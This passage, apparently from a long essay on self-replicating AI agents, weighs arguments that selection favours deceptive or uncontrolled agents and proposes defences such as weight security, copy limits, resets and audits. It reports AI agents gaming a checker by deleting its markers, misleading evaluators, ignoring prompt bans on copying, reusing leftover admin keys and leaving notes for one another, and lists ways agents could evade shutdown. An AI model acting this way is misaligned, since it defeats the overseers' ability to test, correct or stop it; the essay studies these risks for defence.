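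The disagreement is about AI systems that people still select. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that these systems only appear to deceive. A moth whose wing markings fool predators has a stake in the outcome, because the genes for the markings spread if the trick works. According to Boudry, a deployed language model has no such stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

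But developers choose which models to keep and build on partly by their test results. If a model does better by misleading its evaluators, its chance of having successors does depend on deception, which is why deception spreads in Harris's model. Boudry also says that deception lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain deceptive models, but this holds only for deception the companies detect. In Avida, organisms survived the removal test by not replicating while the system was testing them.

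Boudry also distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to a sense of self, from the narrow targets of a program, which sits idle until somebody gives it a task. This is a fair description of a chatbot and a good reason not to assume that intelligence brings ambition. But selection can favour agents that have no such drives. The freelance agents' line about always keeping one job open protected every agent that had it, although none of them wanted to survive.

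Researchers also disagree about how fast such traits could evolve. Hendrycks thinks that millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Boudry expects a desire for self-preservation to take thousands of generations of blind selection, unless someone programs it in. But Boudry also attributes the apparent deception of language models to a talent for continuing stories, learned from human writing. If that is right, the models can already produce self-protective behaviour when a prompt suggests it, and selection only has to find such a prompt. In the simulated arithmetic market, selection took 25 rounds to bring out a habit that the model already had.

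That market also supports another criticism of Hendrycks. Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and Pilgrim and colleagues list it among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. When accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, no agent gained anything by being wrong. A harmful trait can therefore spread as a side effect of an advantageous one, even if AI systems have no selfish drives.

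### When steering lapses

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people do the selecting. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if highly intelligent AIs were to "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Boudry thinks some AI systems probably will go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them.

Feral agents would probably start out fairly docile, but selection could make disobedient ones the majority within months. Feral animals suggest that domestication wears off slowly. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. But suppose that one in a hundred feral agents ignores requests to stop and leaves 20% more copies than the others as a result. If the copies are exact, these agents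 become the majority in the 26th generation, which takes about four months at five days per generation.

Docility trained into the weights should last longer, because copies that edit only their persona files can't remove it. Selection could still favour agents built on less docile models, such as the open-weight models in Palisade's tests that hardly ever refused.

Attempts to remove feral agents would also put them under selection. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Rainey (2023) warns that self-replicating systems can evolve in directions that are hard to predict or control.

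Boudry agrees about resistance but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. Decades of such a race between computer viruses and antivirus software have caused no true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But most computer viruses don't mutate, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, so their record is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison with parasites also assumes that feral AIs would depend on people. A worm on captured computers does, since it needs people to keep the machines running. But the HUN-REN centre fears that AIs would compete with people for vital resources, and competitors have less reason to spare each other. Boudry acknowledges that human hunters drove several large animal species extinct, but expects well-behaved AIs to oppose feral ones. That defence works only if people have enough well-behaved AIs in place and those AIs are about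 as capable as the feral ones.

The two sides also disagree about how close this is. In their July 2026 rejoinder, Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade experiments as evidence that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have broken into computers to copy themselves. But those experiments mainly measured whether AI systems could copy themselves. The surplus copies in the Shanghai experiments come closer to supporting the argument, though over-provisioning is the best explanation for them.

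Müller and colleagues add that if society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. But Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so their disagreement about precaution mainly concerns measures with greater downsides.

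### Replicators that live by trade

Agents outside human control might be harmless. One argument in the online discussion of persona replicators is that fraud and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with honest trade. If that stays true, most independent agents would support themselves by selling something useful, and people would welcome them.

The same discussion includes a reason for doubt: copying an agent takes very few resources. Biologists call species r-selected if they produce many offspring with little effort spent on each, in contrast to those that raise a few with care. Suppose a careful agent builds up a list of clients and makes a copy every four months, three in all, before it shuts down. A careless one makes a copy every week by spamming strangers, and its host deletes it after the third. Both have a reproduction number of 3, but the careful population grows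 by about 84% every four months, while the careless one grows by that much every week. Over four months, the careless population could grow about 30,000-fold if it had the room.

Careless agents would therefore tend to fill any new opportunity first. Once there is no room for more agents, the advantage could shift to those with loyal clients, if clients can tell the two kinds apart. Fraud among people is limited partly because cheats can lose their reputations or go to prison. An agent that can start again under a new name each week has much less to lose. Useful agents also have to spend time and computing power on their clients, which puts them at a disadvantage against agents that steal what they need, unless theft gets those agents removed much sooner.

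### The premises in three settings

Hendrycks's premises do not all hold together in any setting today:

| Premise | Systems chosen by companies and customers | Agents competing in markets | Agents outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet the conditions for evolution | Yes, but with much deliberate design | Yes in simulations, and in practice wherever people copy successful agents | Not yet, since nobody has reported a lasting population |
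| People have little control over which survive | No, though competition can weaken control | Partly, since people set the rules but may not choose the survivors | Yes, by definition |
| Selection favours selfish traits | Usually not, except where buyers gain from harming others or deception fools evaluators | Depends on what the market rewards | Probably, but nobody has tested this with AI agents |

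Domestication is the best analogy for systems that companies and customers choose. Among agents that compete in markets, selection depends more on the payment rules than on anyone's intentions. Hendrycks's argument is strongest, but also most speculative, for agents outside anyone's control. The best evidence for that case comes from digital organisms such as Tierra's parasites, which evolved to exploit their neighbours without anyone rewarding them for it.

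An agent can go from selective breeding to natural selection without any change to its files. Suppose an owner lets an agent sell translations, pay for its own server, and start copies of itself when business is good. While she reads its accounts and deletes the copies that cheat customers, she is acting as a breeder. If she loses interest and the payments continue, the surviving copies will be those that earn enough money and don't provoke the hosting company, whether or not their translations are any good.

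## Ways to limit replication and steer selection

A population of agents can evolve only if its members can be copied, inherit differences, and vary in how well they survive and multiply. Removing any of these conditions stops evolution but may not stop growth, because identical copies can still multiply. Most measures act on only one condition, and many work only on agents whose operators want to control them.

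### Protecting the weights

An agent can't copy its own model without the weights, and the largest models have weights that take a long time to transfer. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, which would take up 10 terabytes at two bytes each. If a company lets only 100 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them out would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. That limit would still allow about 50 million answers a day of 2 kilobytes each. A stolen copy would also need somewhere to run, and Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, thinks the resources required currently rule out self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

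Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends much stronger security, roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, once AI systems can automate research. Such security costs money and slows down the people who work with the model weights daily. It also has to cover agents that already work inside the company. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems.

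These measures don't help with weights that are already public. In the Palisade tests, Claude agents installed copies of Qwen, so even perfect protection of Claude's weights would not have stopped the agents from starting a population of Qwen agents.

### Limiting subagents

A limit of five subagents per agent still allows 19,530 subagents over six generations, because each subagent can start five more. A single limit shared by all of an agent's descendants works better, since a shared limit of 20 caps the total at 20 however the agents divide the work. The platform can also stop any subagent whose operator hasn't renewed its permission to run in the past hour, so that forgotten subagents don't keep running.

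Limiting the number of copies makes large jobs take longer. The platform has to enforce the limit itself, since some models in the Shanghai experiments ignored a ban in their prompt. Even then, an agent that can rent or take over a server elsewhere can start copies that the platform never counts.

### Slowing the spread

Once copies have escaped, defenders can lower the reproduction number, R, by making each attempt at replication less likely to succeed or by leaving each copy less time to try. Halving R stops an outbreak that starts at 1.5 but only slows one that starts at 3. Two independent measures that each halve R would bring it from 3 down to 0.75, so several mediocre defences together can stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone.

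Patching makes replication attempts less likely to succeed. It works less well against an agent that can switch to another flaw, and Guan's worm could use flaws that became public after its model's training. Administrators therefore have to patch soon after a flaw becomes public, which leaves less time to check that the patch doesn't break anything. Many cheap household devices never get patched.

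Network isolation limits how far copies can spread. Every machine in Guan's experiment could connect to every other, and the worm installed copies on 20 of them on average. If administrators had divided the 33 machines into three sealed groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have taken over at most 11 machines. Copies in a group without a suitable processor would also have had no model to direct them. But staff and software need to connect across groups, and every exception gives the worm a possible route.

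Revoking credentials shuts out copies that rely on stolen logins. Defenders need to replace every password and key that a captured machine could have read, because an agent may have saved some for later. In OpenAI's July incident, later agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier ones had left behind. Credentials that expire after an hour limit this problem even if nobody notices the theft, but legitimate programs also stop working if their keys expire and nothing renews them.

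### Companies that can cut an agent off

The author of *Personality Self-Replicators* considers four ways to shut down agents that rent servers and call commercial models, and how the agents might get round them. A worm that runs open weights on captured machines is harder to stop:

| Way to shut an agent down | How an agent could get round it | Effect on a worm with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company deletes its server | Hide the server or use decentralised hosting | Works only on machines that the company hosts |
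| The model provider blocks its calls | Switch models, or split a task so that each call looks harmless | None, because the worm runs its own model |
| The payment service freezes its money | Use cryptocurrency and keep moving to new tokens | None, because the machines' owners pay |
| Someone uses a security flaw in its harness to disable it | Patch the flaw | Could work if the copies share the flaw |

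The essay recommends that these companies plan before an outbreak, while the population is small and hasn't had time to adapt. Hosting companies, for example, could look for servers that call language models frequently, but many honest customers run such servers too. Suppose one server in 10,000 hosts a rogue agent, and a detector flags 99% of those servers and 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent customers for every rogue agent it found. Automatically deleting every flagged server would do more damage than most of the agents would, so somebody has to review them first.

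Futurism quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as warning that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI that has copied itself to thousands of computers. This slightly overstates the problem, since the owners can still clean their machines one by one.

### Why Emotet came back

Even a well-organised clean-up may not last. Emotet was a botnet that spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the computers it captured. Police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021, then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a module that removed the malware in April. That November, computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet.

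People had to rebuild Emotet after its takedown, but a self-copying agent might recover from a single surviving copy. If defenders remove 99.9% of a million copies and the remaining 1,000 double every five days, the population is back to a million after 50 days. Such a takedown lasts only if R then stays below 1, for example because owners have patched their machines. The surviving copies may also be the hardest to remove, like bacteria that survive antibiotics.

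### Keeping copies identical

An operator can prevent agents from evolving by restarting them all from the same files, as the freelance company did at first. To enforce this, the platform can compare each file's checksum with that of the approved version and start only copies that match.

These measures also discard what the agents have learned. In the study by Zhou and Freeman, notes from earlier copies nearly doubled the success rate for installing a model, and notes can help an honest agent just as much. A company could have people review the notes and add the useful ones to the master files. This would be a form of selective breeding, with its pace limited by how fast the reviewers can read.

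Resetting only some of the agents is a compromise. Suppose agents with a harmful line in their persona files leave 20% more copies than the others each night, and the company resets a random fifth of all agents to the master files. The harmful line now multiplies by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 relative to the rest, so it becomes rarer. The average memory still lasts five nights. This defense uses Eigen's error threshold, because the resets make inheritance less reliable. But they remove good habits as well as bad ones. At this rate, any habit that gives a copying advantage below 25% tends to disappear, and a habit with a larger advantage can still spread.

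Agents can also store information outside the files that the operator resets. OpenAI's escaped agents left notes for one another, and an ordinary coding agent could do the same in a comment in shared code. A reset therefore has to cover every place where one agent can write and a later one can read. Resets don't work on agents that have left the operator's control, because those agents have no reason to check their files against an approved version.

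### Choosing what selection rewards

If people want agents to keep learning, they can instead try to control which ones multiply. Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective computational task rather than human judgment, and capping the computing power that any program's successors can receive.

The ceiling keeps one very successful new design from crowding out everything people have already tested. An operator could go further and limit how fast any design's share of the population can grow. If a new design starts at 1% and its share can double each round, it can pass half the population in the sixth round. If its share can grow by only 10% a round, this takes until the 42nd round, which gives inspectors much longer to find a problem but slows the spread of good designs just as much.

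Objective scoring criteria should remove the reward for deception, but they don't get rid of deceptive programs. In the earlier example of four types of program, deception added 0.3 to fitness. Without that bonus, nearly all the programs still end up being the more capable kind after 20 generations, but half are deceptive, the same share as at the start.

It doesn't always remove the reward, either. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checker was entirely automatic, yet an agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the checker looked for. How much Harris's remedy helps depends on how completely a computer can check the result. Algebra can show whether a method for multiplying matrices is correct for every possible input. A coding benchmark tests only a few inputs, so a program can pass it and still be wrong. Nobody has a complete check for honesty or willingness to be shut down. The criteria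 that are hardest to game are therefore the least useful for judging whether a program is safe.

A human veto would catch some programs that score well and behave badly, but fooling the reviewer would then raise a program's fitness again. It may be better to run a separate audit whose results never decide which individual programs get copied. If the audit finds deception, the operator stops the whole search and changes its design. There is still some selection for fooling the audit, because a company under pressure may keep rerunning searches until one passes, but it is much weaker than selection that acts on every program in every round.

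None of this works on agents that take their own computing power.

### Replication in company safety policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter security and deployment rules, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". A comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes this wording.

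In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were. It now believed that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. The stronger safeguards attached to these thresholds are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried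 on, the least careful would set the pace.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed in a similar way. The December 2023 draft tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risk categories. OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached the highest risk level, for example by being able to survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction. The April 2025 version moved autonomous replication and adaptation to its research categories, which OpenAI studies but which do not trigger safeguards by themselves. OpenAI said these categories did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include that a risk be plausible, measurable and severe.

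*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises the 2024 version for saying almost nothing about models that steal their own weights or scheme against their developers. It also notes that the previous policy used the term "containment", which covered a model's escape as well as theft by people, while the 2024 version uses only "security". The 2026 policy addresses part of this criticism with its threshold for misaligned systems, which covers subterfuge. But that threshold concerns sabotage, mostly inside AI companies, not agents that spread outside them.

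The website Live in the Future argues that safeguards were weakened at almost the same time as capabilities rose. The dates don't quite fit, since Anthropic weakened its threshold in 2024, before the models that did well in Palisade's tests existed. A fairer complaint is that Anthropic did not restore the threshold once models had the ability. Anthropic has a point that copying does little harm by itself. However, copying can make another failure permanent, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but not from a thousand captured servers it has copied itself onto.

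A stricter threshold at either company would still have a limited effect, because each company's policy covers only its own models. The replicators that worried Zhou and Freeman would run on small open-weight models from other developers.

### Replication in law

The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible risks of general-purpose AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-replication among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risks, but this capability does not by itself trigger particular safeguards.

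This part of the code applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would take about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the threshold. The models best suited to household devices could easily fall outside the rules that mention replication.

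California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, does not name self-replication, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An agent that copied itself to escape shutdown might meet that definition if it could cause harm on the scale the law requires, but copying itself with its owner's approval would not count as evasion.

### Preparing for replicators that stay

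In October 2026 Anthropic advised people to make their systems harder for replicators to spread through, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Hardening systems lowers R. Preparing for replicators that nobody can eliminate means limiting the harm a captured device can do, for instance by blocking a television's access to the computer that holds a family's bank details.

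Slow growth would give defenders some time. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If a replicator started on one group of 15 TV boxes and doubled every three days, it would have about 15,000 devices after 30 days and nearly two million after 51, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak.
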